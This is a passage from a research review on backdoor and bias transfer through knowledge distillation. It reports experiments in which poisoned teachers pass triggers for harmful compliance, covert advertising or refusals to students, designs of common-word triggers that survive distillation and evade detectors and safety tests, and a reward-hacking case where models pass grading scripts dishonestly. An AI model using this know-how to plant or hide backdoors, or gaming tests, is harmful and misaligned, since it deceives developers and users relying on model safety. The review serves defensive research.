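In a stealthier version, Chaudhari and colleagues used 25 examples (0.25%), all from a task of summarising product reviews. The teacher then advertised in 69.4% of its summaries and the student in 76.9%, but neither did so on other tasks. Logit distillation raised the students' rates by up to 4% compared with sequence distillation. Five other biases, including phishing links and insecure code, passed to students under full fine-tuning, and each was more frequent in the student than in the teacher.

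#### What the detectors missed

Chaudhari and colleagues ran several detectors on the planted examples:

| Detector | Planted examples | Clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the text) | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0% toxic | 0% toxic |
| Regard (attitude to social groups) | 32.9% negative | 61.4% negative |
| HONEST (hurtful phrases) | 0.008 | 0.006 |

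A 32B Qwen2 model that rated examples for bias from 1 to 10 also gave the planted ones scores as low as those of clean text. The poisoned models' accuracy on general knowledge questions stayed about the same, so a standard benchmark would not have raised suspicion.

These detectors are designed to flag hateful or unnatural text, not polite advertisements. They were also tested on the hardest version of the problem, because so few of the teacher's examples were planted. The student's developer has a better chance of detecting the bias, because most of the teacher's answers name the same unknown company, and a simple count of brand names might expose it. By contrast, the sentiments that Draganov and colleagues planted could pass to a student through answers that never mentioned their subject.

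Other biases have no such keyword. One teacher set 76% of its children's poems in the United States without being asked, and its student did so in 89%. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest writing rules for each task, such as a ban on recommending other products in a review summary, and having a language model check every training example against them. This check would catch the bias in the poems only if someone had written a rule about where they are set.

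## Backdoors when the student learns from a fixed dataset

A student inherits a backdoor less easily than a general tendency, because the teacher's answers rarely show it. Most of the answers from Chaudhari and colleagues' teachers advertised Gibble, so the students had thousands of advertisements to learn from. A backdoored teacher answers ordinary prompts normally, so if the trigger never occurs in the distillation data, the student may have no examples of the backdoored behaviour to learn from.

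Despite this protection, a backdoor can pass to the student if its trigger consists of common words and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. It can also pass if someone slips prompts containing the trigger into the data.

### Rare triggers and common words

De Muri and colleagues began with six published backdoors, each of which makes a model comply with harmful requests when its trigger is present. The teachers were backdoored versions of Llama 2. The student, a clean Llama 2 Chat 7B of the same size, learned by logit distillation on Alpaca's instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

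| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several rare words | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several rare words together | 36.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A statement of the year | 21.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A mention of one company | 19.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
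| A code word at the end | 93.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

No student complied with more than 5.7% of the requests, and the trigger never raised a student's compliance rate by more than 3 percentage points. But five of the six teachers had weak backdoors, so their students had little to inherit. The last row is the most convincing, since a backdoor that worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher almost disappeared in the student.

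The trigger words occur in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. De Muri and colleagues therefore designed triggers of three words that are common individually but rare in combination. In Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, each word of one such trigger appears about 3,800 to 5,400 times, but all three appear together only 128 times. With this trigger, a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B complied with 99% of harmful requests. After distillation on Alpaca, its 3B student complied with 23.9% when the trigger was present and 1.9% when it was absent. The student's rate reached 59.9% with the most successful combination of triggers and data.

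Without the trigger, the backdoored student scored 1.9%, which looked safer than the roughly 10% for students of a clean teacher. The backdoored teacher was also trained to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and its student picked up this behaviour. A developer who compared these students on an ordinary safety test would have preferred the backdoored one.

### How part of a trigger leaks through probabilities

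Suppose a backdoor makes the teacher answer in French when three particular words are present. Training rarely teaches such a rule exactly, so each word may make French slightly more likely by itself. Suppose each word adds 4 to the log-odds of a French answer, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).

| Trigger words in the prompt | Log-odds of French | Probability of French |
|---|---|---|
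| 0 | −11 | 0.002% |
| 1 | −7 | 0.09% |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% |

Suppose also that 10,000 training instructions contain exactly one of the words. Under sequence distillation, the teacher starts about nine of its 10,000 answers in French, and a developer who deletes those nine removes nearly all the evidence. Under logit distillation, the student is trained on the teacher's 0.09% probability of starting in French for all 10,000 instructions. Each push towards French is tiny, about 0.0009 on the scale of the earlier three-token example, but it recurs every time. A student that learns what each word contributes and adds these contributions will answer in French 73% of the time when an instruction contains all three words, even if it never saw them together in training.

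De Muri and colleagues tested whether common words carry the backdoor in this way. They removed every instruction containing a trigger word from Alpaca, then put them back in stages. The student acquired more of the backdoor as more instructions were restored, and most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words. But this does not fully explain the transfer, because triggers consisting of a single common word transferred poorly even though the student often saw the whole trigger.

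The planted French output passed to the student more strongly than harmful compliance did, at 62.8% after distillation on Alpaca, with a false trigger rate of 1.9%. This may be because nothing else in English training data makes French words more likely.

### How well the attacker must predict the data

An attacker who wants to use common words must know which words will be common in the developer's dataset. Many developers use the same public datasets, so the attacker may guess correctly. De Muri and colleagues chose triggers for one, two or three datasets and distilled the 3B Llama student on each. The table shows how often the student complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

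| Datasets the attacker expected | Distilled on Alpaca | Distilled on ShareGPT (conversations) | Distilled on CodeAlpaca (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Alpaca, ShareGPT | 13.8% | 37.7% | 11.8% |
| Alpaca, ShareGPT, CodeAlpaca | 16.9% | 59.9% | 36.9% |

When the attacker expected only Alpaca, distilling on another dataset cut the backdoor's success by more than half. Expecting more datasets made the backdoor more successful overall but weakened it on Alpaca. The test inserted the trigger words for all expected datasets at once, so an input could contain up to nine instead of three. The extra words alone may have raised the highest figure.

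A backdoor can survive distillation even if the attacker guesses the wrong dataset, provided the guessed dataset contains similar text. A French backdoor with words chosen from Alpaca succeeded in 50.2% of cases after distillation on programming tasks, but in only 10.6% after distillation on mathematics. Backdoors built from words in mathematics problems transferred poorly to other subjects, where those words are rare. De Muri and colleagues conclude that an attacker often needs only partial information about the dataset.

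The developer's training settings mattered about as much as the attacker's guess. Raising the learning rate for full fine-tuning increased the student's attack success rate on Alpaca from 23.9% to 59.6%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 60% to 51%. LoRA did not protect the student, since a higher learning rate raised its attack success rate from 22.9% to 48.2% and lowered its MMLU score by only 2 points.

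Success rates can also overstate how much of a backdoor passed to the student. A Qwen2.5 3B student of a 7B teacher complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, so most of the apparent success came from the student refusing less often in general. When a Llama 2 teacher taught a Mistral student of the same size, the trigger made no difference (20.7% with it and 21.1% without). The French backdoor did pass from Llama 2 to Mistral, with an attack success rate of 68.6% and a false trigger rate of 3.3%. Shared starting weights are therefore not essential when the trigger words are common.

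### Text, probabilities and the size of the student

All of these students saw the teacher's probabilities, so the experiments do not show whether its text alone would have been enough to pass on the backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues compared training on probabilities with training on text. Their teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and a 4B Gemma 4 model, learned to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and did so at least 98.5% of the time. Each teacher taught two students, a copy of its original model without the backdoor and a smaller model from the same family.

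The students learned from 3,000 factual questions in Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers written by people, or from 3,000 prompts to continue a number sequence. None of this data demonstrated the backdoor. The table shows how often a judge model found that students refused requests containing a trigger made of common words. "Text" means sequence distillation and "probabilities" means logit distillation, which covered the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position.

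| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Dolly, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (same size) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (smaller) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B (same size) | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B (smaller) | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

At least on ordinary questions, students picked up almost none of the backdoor from the teacher's text but a great deal of it from the teacher's probabilities. The same pattern held for three other triggers. Averaged over all four, students trained on text refused 1.7% of the triggered requests, compared with 20.5% for students trained on probabilities and 2.2% for models that had not been through distillation.

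The teacher's text may still have left a faint trace of the backdoor in the student. Mansurov and colleagues measured the probability each student assigned to the exact refusal sentence its teacher had learned. In the 4B Gemma student, the sentence's average log-probability per token rose from −3.20 to −1.38 after training on the teacher's Dolly answers, and to −0.58 after training on the teacher's probabilities. But they did not measure a student of a clean teacher, so some of this rise may come from learning the teacher's general style.

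The smaller students inherited less of the backdoor, but they also lacked the teacher's starting weights, so size may not be the cause. Each result also comes from a single training run. Other results give little reason to expect much protection from small size. In De Muri and colleagues' experiments, the trigger raised harmful compliance by 22 points in a 3B student of an 8B Llama teacher and by 20 points in a Llama 2 student as large as its teacher. Despite its smaller size and separate weights, the 2B Gemma student still refused more than half of the triggered requests.

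#### Whether students learn the trigger itself

The three other triggers were an invented word and two arbitrary five-digit numbers, which should almost never occur in factual questions. After logit distillation on those questions, the 4B Gemma student still refused 41.5–46% of requests containing one of these triggers, and the 2B student refused 17–27%. The two Qwen students refused 6.5–17%. This conflicts with De Muri and colleagues' finding that rare triggers do not pass to students, even when the students learn from the teacher's probabilities.

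The behaviours differ, which may explain part of the conflict. Chat models already refuse some requests, so a student needs only a small change to refuse more, whereas complying with harmful requests goes against its safety training.

Alternatively, the students may have learned to refuse any request with something odd in it. Mansurov and colleagues found that the same-size Qwen student gave the trigger as its reason in 14 of 60 refusals prompted by rare triggers. When the number 19152 was inserted into a question about the best countries to visit, the student refused, saying the year might be a mistake. Such a refusal is hard to recognise as a backdoor because it looks like a sensible response to a typing error.

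Inserting other odd strings can show whether a model responds only to its intended trigger. *Inherited or Learned?* tested models with backdoors triggered by a rare two-letter string, using both the trigger and six other two-letter strings. Three of its Qwen2.5 3B teachers, trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt, refused 99% of the time after a wrong string, as often as after the right one. Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered requests only with requests that had no inserted string, so their students may have inherited a response to odd strings in general rather than to the intended trigger.

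*Inherited or Learned?* also distilled teachers into smaller students on data without the trigger. Those students refused no more often after the trigger than after the control strings. But the study counted an answer as a refusal only if it began with the exact refusal sentence. By a similar measure, Mansurov and colleagues' students would all have scored 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time, because their refusals were worded differently. An experiment with control strings and a judge that recognises paraphrases could settle whether students can acquire rare triggers from their teachers' probabilities.

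### Does benchmark knowledge pass through numbers?

Mansurov and colleagues contrast backdoors with knowledge of a benchmark, which they report can pass to students even through number sequences. This fits their argument that a broad property affects far more of a teacher's outputs than a backdoor does.

They trained teachers on multiple-choice questions from one of two science tests, GPQA or ARC-Challenge. For GPQA, the teacher's training set included all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the subset used for testing, so the teacher could memorise the answers. For ARC-Challenge, the training and test questions were different. The students saw no questions from either test.

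Distillation can change a student's test score even if the teacher was not trained on the test. Mansurov and colleagues checked for this only with the Qwen3-0.6B student, by repeating its training with a Qwen3-1.7B teacher that had not been trained on the tests. Before distillation, the student scored 26.3% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, and 50.0% on ARC-Challenge.

| Training of the student | GPQA Diamond: clean teacher | GPQA Diamond: trained teacher | ARC-Challenge: clean teacher | ARC-Challenge: trained teacher |
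|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text | 28.3% | 29.8% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| Numbers, probabilities | 28.3% | 29.3% | 52.0% | 55.5% |
| Dolly, text | 26.3% | 31.3% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Dolly, probabilities | 25.8% | 29.8% | 49.0% | 56.7% |

On GPQA Diamond, the net gain from the trained teacher's number sequences was 1.5 percentage points, or three questions. The standard error of a single score is about 3 points, so this gain is no evidence that memorised answers passed through the number sequences. The largest gain, from Dolly text, was only ten questions.

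ARC-Challenge provides much better evidence, with almost 1,200 test questions and a net gain of 8.9 points from number sequences. The two clean-teacher results with numbers suggest that training runs can vary by several points, but all four comparisons favour the trained teacher. It is less clear what the student learned, because the teacher had practised answering with a single letter and the test used the same format. The student may have become better at choosing letters without learning any science.

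The result is also surprising because the 0.6B student and its teacher had different starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between such models. Qwen's developers distilled both student and teacher from the same larger models, which may have made them more alike than independently trained models.

The Gemma students add little evidence because their teacher had no improvement to pass on. It scored 88.6% on ARC-Challenge after training for it, slightly less than the 89.4% it had scored before. Training on number sequences changed the students' scores on that test by at most half a point.

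The contrast between broad properties and backdoors is also less sharp than it appears. Number sequences raised the same-size Qwen student's GPQA score by 3.1 points, which Mansurov and colleagues count as transfer. Dolly text raised the same student's rate of triggered refusals by 3.0 points, which they count as almost none. Measured as a share of what the teacher had acquired, which is a fairer comparison, the gains are still only about 9% and 3%. It is plausible that broad properties transfer better than backdoors, and the ARC-Challenge results support this, but the GPQA results do not.

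### When the trigger gets into the data

If the distillation data includes prompts with the trigger, the teacher's responses demonstrate the backdoor and can pass it on to the student. Such prompts could enter the data when a developer collects prompts from public sources. In the main experiments of *Inherited or Learned?*, 150 of 3,000 prompts (5%) contained the trigger. The study used a Qwen teacher with 3B parameters and a 0.5B student, as well as Llama pairs of 3B and 1B and Gemma pairs of 4B and 1B. When the trigger was always at the end of the prompt, distilled students in all three families refused 95–97% of prompts containing it.

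These results do not show that the students inherited the backdoor from the teacher, because students could learn it from the data alone. In the same study, Llama and Gemma students were trained without a teacher, on human answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal to the 150 triggered ones. They refused 87–93% of the time when the trigger was present. A clean teacher would therefore not have protected them from an attacker who could write both prompts and answers.

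The 0.5B Qwen student did need the teacher. It refused about 10% of triggered prompts without a teacher, 62% after training on the teacher's text, and 95% after training on text and probabilities. The difference between 10% and 62% is odd because both students saw the same refusals to the same triggered prompts, and only the answers to the other 2,850 prompts differed. The study suggests that the teacher's text was easier for the student to fit than human writing, which left more of the student's limited capacity for the rare triggered examples.

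The Qwen student learned essentially nothing about the trigger from 60 triggered prompts, and increasing the number from 150 to 300 made little further difference. The dataset always had 3,000 prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of triggered prompts or their percentage matters. If the number matters, 150 triggered prompts could be just as effective among a million clean ones, where they would be much harder to notice.

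The training data also affected how precise the backdoor was, and a student's backdoor can be narrower or broader than its teacher's. Some Qwen teachers refused after almost any string at the end of a prompt, while their students refused after 95% of true triggers and 44% of wrong ones. When the trigger could appear anywhere in the prompt, the Qwen students did not learn it, refusing after 16% of true triggers and 19% of wrong ones. Gemma students learned such a trigger but responded to wrong strings more often than their teachers did.

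### Lessons from image and text classifiers

Research on classifiers had already suggested that triggers have to occur in the student's data. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, found that earlier backdoors in image classifiers succeeded only 1.4% of the time on average after distillation on trusted images. Their own trigger, high variance in an image's brightness, occurs naturally in some images in any dataset, and it still worked more than 98% of the time. De Muri and colleagues' triggers use common words, which also occur naturally in datasets, but a single word is only part of the trigger, while a high-variance image contains all of it.

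Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, studied models that classify short texts. Traditional triggers that worked 100% of the time in the teacher worked less than 20% of the time in students. Triggers that the researchers had optimised against a simulated student worked much more often. The table shows how often they made models classify film reviews as positive.

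| Teacher | Students and attack success rates |
|---|---|
| BERT-Large (340M) | 110M: 92%; 66M: 87%; 12M: 77% |
| OPT (6.7B) | 350M: 85%; 1.3B: 92%; 2.7B: 60% |

The student's size had no consistent effect. Smaller BERT students inherited less of the backdoor, but among the OPT students, the largest inherited the least. The attacker was assumed to know the developer's dataset and the type of model.

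Some of this success may not come from inherited backdoors. Cheng and colleagues took their trigger words from examples with the target label, and report that the triggers remained effective even when the teacher was clean. Such words can mislead a classifier that has no backdoor. For example, "delightful" might make a bad review look good. *BackWeak* (2025) avoids this problem in image classifiers by using triggers that have almost no effect on a clean model. Any study of inherited backdoors needs to test its triggers on a student of a clean teacher to rule out this explanation.

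#### A clean teacher and poisoned data

An attacker who cannot alter the teacher may still be able to alter the dataset. Ordinary poisoned examples, which pair a trigger with a wrong label, work poorly in distillation because a clean teacher still gives the correct label when the trigger is present. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, showed this by varying how much the student learned from the dataset's labels rather than from the teacher. On a set of small photographs, the attack succeeded almost every time when the student learned only from the labels, and almost never when it learned only from the teacher.

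Ma and colleagues then used images that looked like deer to a person but that the clean teacher already classified as frogs. Each image also carried a small white square. The label and the teacher's prediction were now both "frog", so the student learned to associate the square with frogs. With the most reliable kinds of manipulation, the student answered "frog" for at least 99% of ordinary deer photographs with the square, compared with about 4% for a student trained on clean data.

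Shrinking the student from 11.2 million to 3.0 million parameters did not stop the attack, which succeeded 99–100% of the time at eight sizes in that range. It worked even though the students started from random weights and so did not share the teacher's starting weights. When the attacker poisoned only 10% of the deer images, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time. Ma and colleagues tested one pair of labels on these photographs, and the attack depends on finding inputs that reliably fool the teacher.

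### Backdoors that are dormant in the teacher

*Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a backdoor in image classifiers that, unlike the earlier examples, was active in neither the teacher nor the data. The teacher classified images correctly even when they contained the trigger, and the detection methods that Chen and colleagues tested did not reveal the backdoor. After distillation on clean images, however, the student misclassified images with the trigger.

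This is possible because a student never copies its teacher exactly. Even if the two agree on the training images, they may respond differently to other images, and the teacher's outputs influence how the student responds to those. Chen and colleagues trained the teacher together with a simulated student, adjusting the teacher so that it would behave correctly itself but a student that imitated it on clean images would acquire the backdoor.

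In a simpler method, Chen and colleagues took a teacher with a backdoor designed to survive distillation and trained it further until the trigger fell just short of changing its answers. They expected the student's small deviations from the teacher to reactivate the backdoor, but often they did not. They attribute this to the extra training, which did not account for how the student would learn. A dormant backdoor of this kind is therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

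In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, the attack worked across several datasets, network designs and distillation methods, and the attacker did not need to know which method the developer would use. No one has shown that it works in language models, where the student learns from long sequences of tokens instead of single labels. Chen and colleagues advise developers to test every distilled student for backdoors, even if the teacher has passed a security check and the data is clean.

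## Backdoors strengthened by live teacher feedback or by added clean data

Training a student on a teacher's text rarely passes on a backdoor if none of the training prompts contain the trigger. When a few do, two ordinary training choices can make the student's backdoor much stronger. One is on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores answers that the student writes. The other is mixing clean examples with the poisoned ones, which most developers would expect to weaken the backdoor.

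### Feedback on the student's own answers

Fu and colleagues trained teachers to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a certain rare word inside a harmless background sentence. The students started as chat models without the backdoor. They trained on about 10,000 prompts without answers, and a few of those prompts contained the trigger. The loss covered the full vocabulary, and training took a single pass of 150 updates.

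When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students' attack success rates ranged from 31.7% to 71.7% across four teacher-student pairs: Llama 3.2 3B teaching a copy of the same size, the same model teaching a 1B student, Qwen2.5 7B teaching 1.5B, and Qwen3 32B teaching 8B. At 2%, several pairs exceeded 60%, and false trigger rates generally stayed low. Also at 2%, another backdoor, which reversed the label of a film review, worked more than 90% of the time in every pair, and one that made the student write like a pirate worked 69–77% of the time.

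For the same-size Llama pair, Fu and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with three methods that use fixed answers from the teacher. The trigger was in 2% of the prompts each time.

| Method | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Conditional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, reverse KL | 89.2% ± 8.8 | 15.8% ± 13.8 | 73.3 ± 11.8 |
| Sequence distillation | 56.7% ± 10.4 | 6.7% ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 13.2 |
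| Logit distillation, forward KL | 61.7% ± 7.6 | 8.3% ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.8 |
| Reverse KL on fixed answers | 53.3% ± 2.9 | 16.7% ± 12.6 | 36.7 ± 10.4 |

The ranges are wide, especially for the false trigger rates of the two reverse-KL methods, and appear to be standard deviations over three training runs. If so, the conditional gap under on-policy distillation is two to three standard errors larger than under sequence or logit distillation, which is suggestive but not conclusive. It is about four standard errors larger than under reverse KL on fixed answers. This last comparison is the most informative because the two methods use the same loss and differ only in the source of the answers.

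A plausible reason is that a backdoored teacher seldom refuses a triggered request, so its fixed answers contain few refusals for the student to unlearn. A student that writes its own answers starts by refusing, and the teacher's feedback then discourages those refusals. But the student in this comparison had the same size and starting weights as the teacher, so the advantage of on-policy distillation might differ in a smaller student.

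### Why removing harmful answers did not help

Fu and colleagues tested whether the student acquires the backdoor only because it occasionally writes a harmful answer to a triggered request, which the teacher then reinforces. They deleted the student's harmful answers and trained it only on the rest. Attack success still rose with the share of triggered prompts, much as before, so the teacher's probabilities on harmless answers were evidently enough to pass on the backdoor.

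An invented example shows how. Suppose that an answer to a harmful request can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and that the teacher gives these words the following probabilities:

| Teacher's input | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Request without the trigger | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Request with the trigger | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Fu and colleagues split the teacher's log-probabilities into a shared part M and a part Δ that depends on the trigger. If ℓ_C is a token's log-probability without the trigger and ℓ_T is its log-probability with it, then

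M = (ℓ_C + ℓ_T)/2 and Δ = (ℓ_C − ℓ_T)/2

For "Sure", ℓ_C is −4.61 and ℓ_T is −0.21, so M is −2.41 and Δ is −2.20. M + Δ equals ℓ_C, the value without the trigger, and M − Δ equals ℓ_T, the value with it.

In one test, Fu and colleagues removed Δ and trained the student on M alone, rescaled so its probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the teacher's probability of "Sure" becomes 17% whether or not the trigger is present, so the student has no difference to learn. The conditional gap fell to nearly zero in all four pairs.

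In another test, they kept Δ but swapped the triggered and clean probabilities in half of the prompt pairs, so that half of the triggered prompts favoured "Sure" and half favoured "Sorry", as did the clean prompts. This also weakened the backdoor, and in some cases the students responded more strongly without the trigger than with it. A difference in the teacher's probabilities is therefore not enough unless the trigger consistently shifts them towards the same answer.

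The same numbers explain why the filter failed. Let δ(v) be the log of the ratio between the teacher's probability of token v with the trigger and without it, which equals −2Δ. Under reverse KL, the trigger changes the push on the token's score by an amount proportional to

S(v) × [δ(v) − average of δ]

where S(v) is the student's probability of the token and the average is weighted by the student's probabilities. Suppose the student starts out like the teacher without the trigger. Then δ is 4.39 for "Sure" and −1.65 for "Sorry", and the average is −1.59. The push on "Sure" is 0.01 × (4.39 + 1.59), or about 0.06 upwards, with an equal push downwards on "Sorry".

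The loss covers the whole vocabulary, so it pushes the student toward "Sure" even when the student writes "Sorry" and goes on to refuse. Filtering the data to keep only refusals therefore does not remove the signal. Each update makes "Sure" more likely, which makes the next push stronger.

### Few triggered prompts, many passes

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) found similar transfer in Qwen2.5 models in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* The teachers refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present, so a developer might well choose them to make a student safer. The researchers mixed a few triggered prompts with 1,000 clean ones and trained the students for up to 16 passes through the data.

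| Teacher and student | Triggered prompts | Attack success earlier in training | After 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 3B | 10 | near 0% after 8 passes | 67% |
| 7B to 7B | 10 | low until the last two passes | 27% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 10 | near 0% throughout | near 0% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 30 | near 0% after 8 passes | 81% |
| 7B to 3B | 10 | near 0% throughout | near 0% |
| 7B to 3B | 50 | near 0% after 4 passes | 87% |

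A low attack success rate can therefore simply mean that training stopped early. Without the trigger, the students seldom complied with harmful requests at any stage. The same-size students complied less often than before distillation, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

The smaller students, which also lacked the teacher's starting weights, needed more triggered prompts. The two studies are closer than their percentages suggest, since 0.5% of Fu and colleagues' prompts was about 50, while 3% of Luo and colleagues' was 30. The number of times the trigger appears in training is probably a better guide than its share of the data.

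Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to how they computed the loss. They used only the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position, so training does not directly raise the probability of a token the teacher favours until that token is among those 16. In the 3B pair, the overlap between the teacher's and student's likely tokens grew slowly for eight passes and then faster, and attack success rose at the same time.

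Scoring only the token the student wrote delayed the backdoor further. In the 1.5B student with 5% triggered prompts, attack success after ten passes was still near zero, compared with about 70% when the loss used 16 tokens and about 85% when it used four. If overlap were the whole explanation, attack success should have risen more slowly with four tokens than with 16.

### Why the teacher's text was enough this time

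The 56.7% for sequence distillation seems to contradict Mansurov and colleagues' finding that students acquired almost nothing from a backdoored teacher's text. The results differ because Mansurov and colleagues' data contained no examples of the backdoor, while nearly 200 of the prompts in Fu and colleagues' comparison contained the trigger. A teacher with an attack success rate of at least 85% would have answered most of those prompts harmfully, so the student could learn the backdoor directly from the answers.

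Differences in students' exposure to the trigger explain most of the disagreement about sequence distillation. In *Inherited or Learned?*, students learned the trigger only when enough of their prompts contained it. Exposure is not always necessary, however, because logit distillation can pass on a backdoor through common words.

The position of the trigger in a student's training data also affects where in a prompt the trigger works. In the same study, three Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt also refused 44%, 84% and 89% of requests when it was in the middle. Their students, whose training data had the trigger only at the end, refused 85–88% of requests with it at the end and 10–14% with it in the middle. The students' backdoor matched their own training data more closely than the teachers' behaviour.

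On-policy distillation makes the exposure harder to notice because its data contains only prompts, whereas a developer who inspects data for sequence distillation might find the harmful answers.

### What the defences need to know

Fu and colleagues' defence looks for a rare word in each prompt, replaces it with a synonym and has the teacher score the student's answer under both versions of the prompt. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from the rewritten version. In the same-size Llama pair, the defence reduced attack success from 89.2% to 15.0% and the false trigger rate from 15.8% to 5.0%.

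The developer has to know what kind of trigger to expect, though not the trigger itself. The search skips common words, so it would probably miss the combinations of common words that De Muri and colleagues designed. The defence also makes the student lose some ability. With the loosest threshold tested, the student scored 64.3% on the knowledge test MMLU, but attack success was 40.0%. The recommended threshold lowered the MMLU score to 59.8%, and the strictest lowered it to 53.2% while reducing attack success to 6.7%.

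The conditional gap alone would not have shown which defence was best. An older method called ONION, which deletes words that seem out of place, left a slightly smaller gap than the new method (9.2 points versus 10.0), but its students complied with 30.8% of harmful requests with the trigger and 21.7% without it.

Luo and colleagues tried a defence that requires no assumption about the trigger. It scores only the token the student wrote and caps how strongly the teacher can reward or penalise that token. This often delayed the backdoor, but the benefit shrank as training continued, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell when to stop training.

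### Clean examples that strengthen the poison

With on-policy distillation, more triggered prompts generally produced a stronger backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples while keeping the poisoned ones the same also strengthened the backdoor. They named the effect after homeopathy, the pseudoscience in which diluting a remedy supposedly makes it stronger.

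Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, with Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student, so they share starting weights. The researchers instructed the teacher to answer everything in German, then had it continue lists containing only numbers for a user named Michael. A student trained with LoRA on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the student answered in German to 72.0% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

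Additional training does not explain this. Students trained on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the mixture required still never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists, the rate of German answers never exceeded 4.0%. In a 4B Gemma 3 model with 15,000 poisoned lists, adding clean lists raised that rate from 0% to 98.7%.

When the total stayed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest with a mix of clean and poisoned lists. Qwen students never answered in German if all the lists were clean or all were poisoned, and the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. A repetition with new data and slightly different settings reached only 36.7% with 30% poisoned and peaked with 35% poisoned, so the overall rise and fall in the rate is more reliable than the exact percentages.

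In other experiments, clean data weakened a hidden trait. Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated subliminal transfer by taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher, and Tang and Yen's students lost a disposition when enough of the answers came from the original model. Clean data probably had this effect because nothing in those prompts distinguished the clean examples from the others. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine set-ups they tried.

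The clean data also has to resemble the poison. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate to 0%, while replacing half of them usually left some of the effect. The effect also requires a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned ones produced some German answers, but 400 produced none.

### The same effect without a teacher

In three other experiments, the poisoned answers did not come from a teacher, so neither distillation nor shared starting weights can be responsible.

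The most worrying case concerns reward hacking, which means passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. In one training example, the task is to define a term using a high proportion of technical words, and the answer is only a list of such words. The system prompt in each poisoned example described passing the grading script as the only goal. Developers use such prompts, known as inoculation prompts, so that a model will associate the bad behaviour with the request and behave well otherwise. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt.

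Clarke and colleagues then asked the students unrelated questions and used a language model to look for misaligned answers, such as dangerous medical advice. Under the inoculation prompt, students trained only on the poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest clean, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. The researchers reported each run at its worst point in training, which inflates the rates slightly, but students trained only on clean data reached 5.4% by the same method.

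In the second experiment, the poisoned examples used bird names that have fallen out of use since the 1830s. Training on such names can make a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century. After training on 600 of these examples, all addressed to a user named Michael, Qwen3-8B answered this way in 8.1% of its replies to him. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names for other users raised the rate to 71.9%. The judge model was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that it had counted as 19th-century in related Gemma runs, and only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century character.

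The third experiment used a small classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues poisoned the training data with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". They then tested whether the patch would also make the classifier read a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7, although the training data labelled those digits correctly. It did so 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of other digits instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

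### Two possible causes of the trait

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a regression on two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Every poisoned example contains both, so the data does not show which of them goes with German. Let t be the share of the trait that the student attributes to the task and g the share it attributes to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the student minimises

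n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g²

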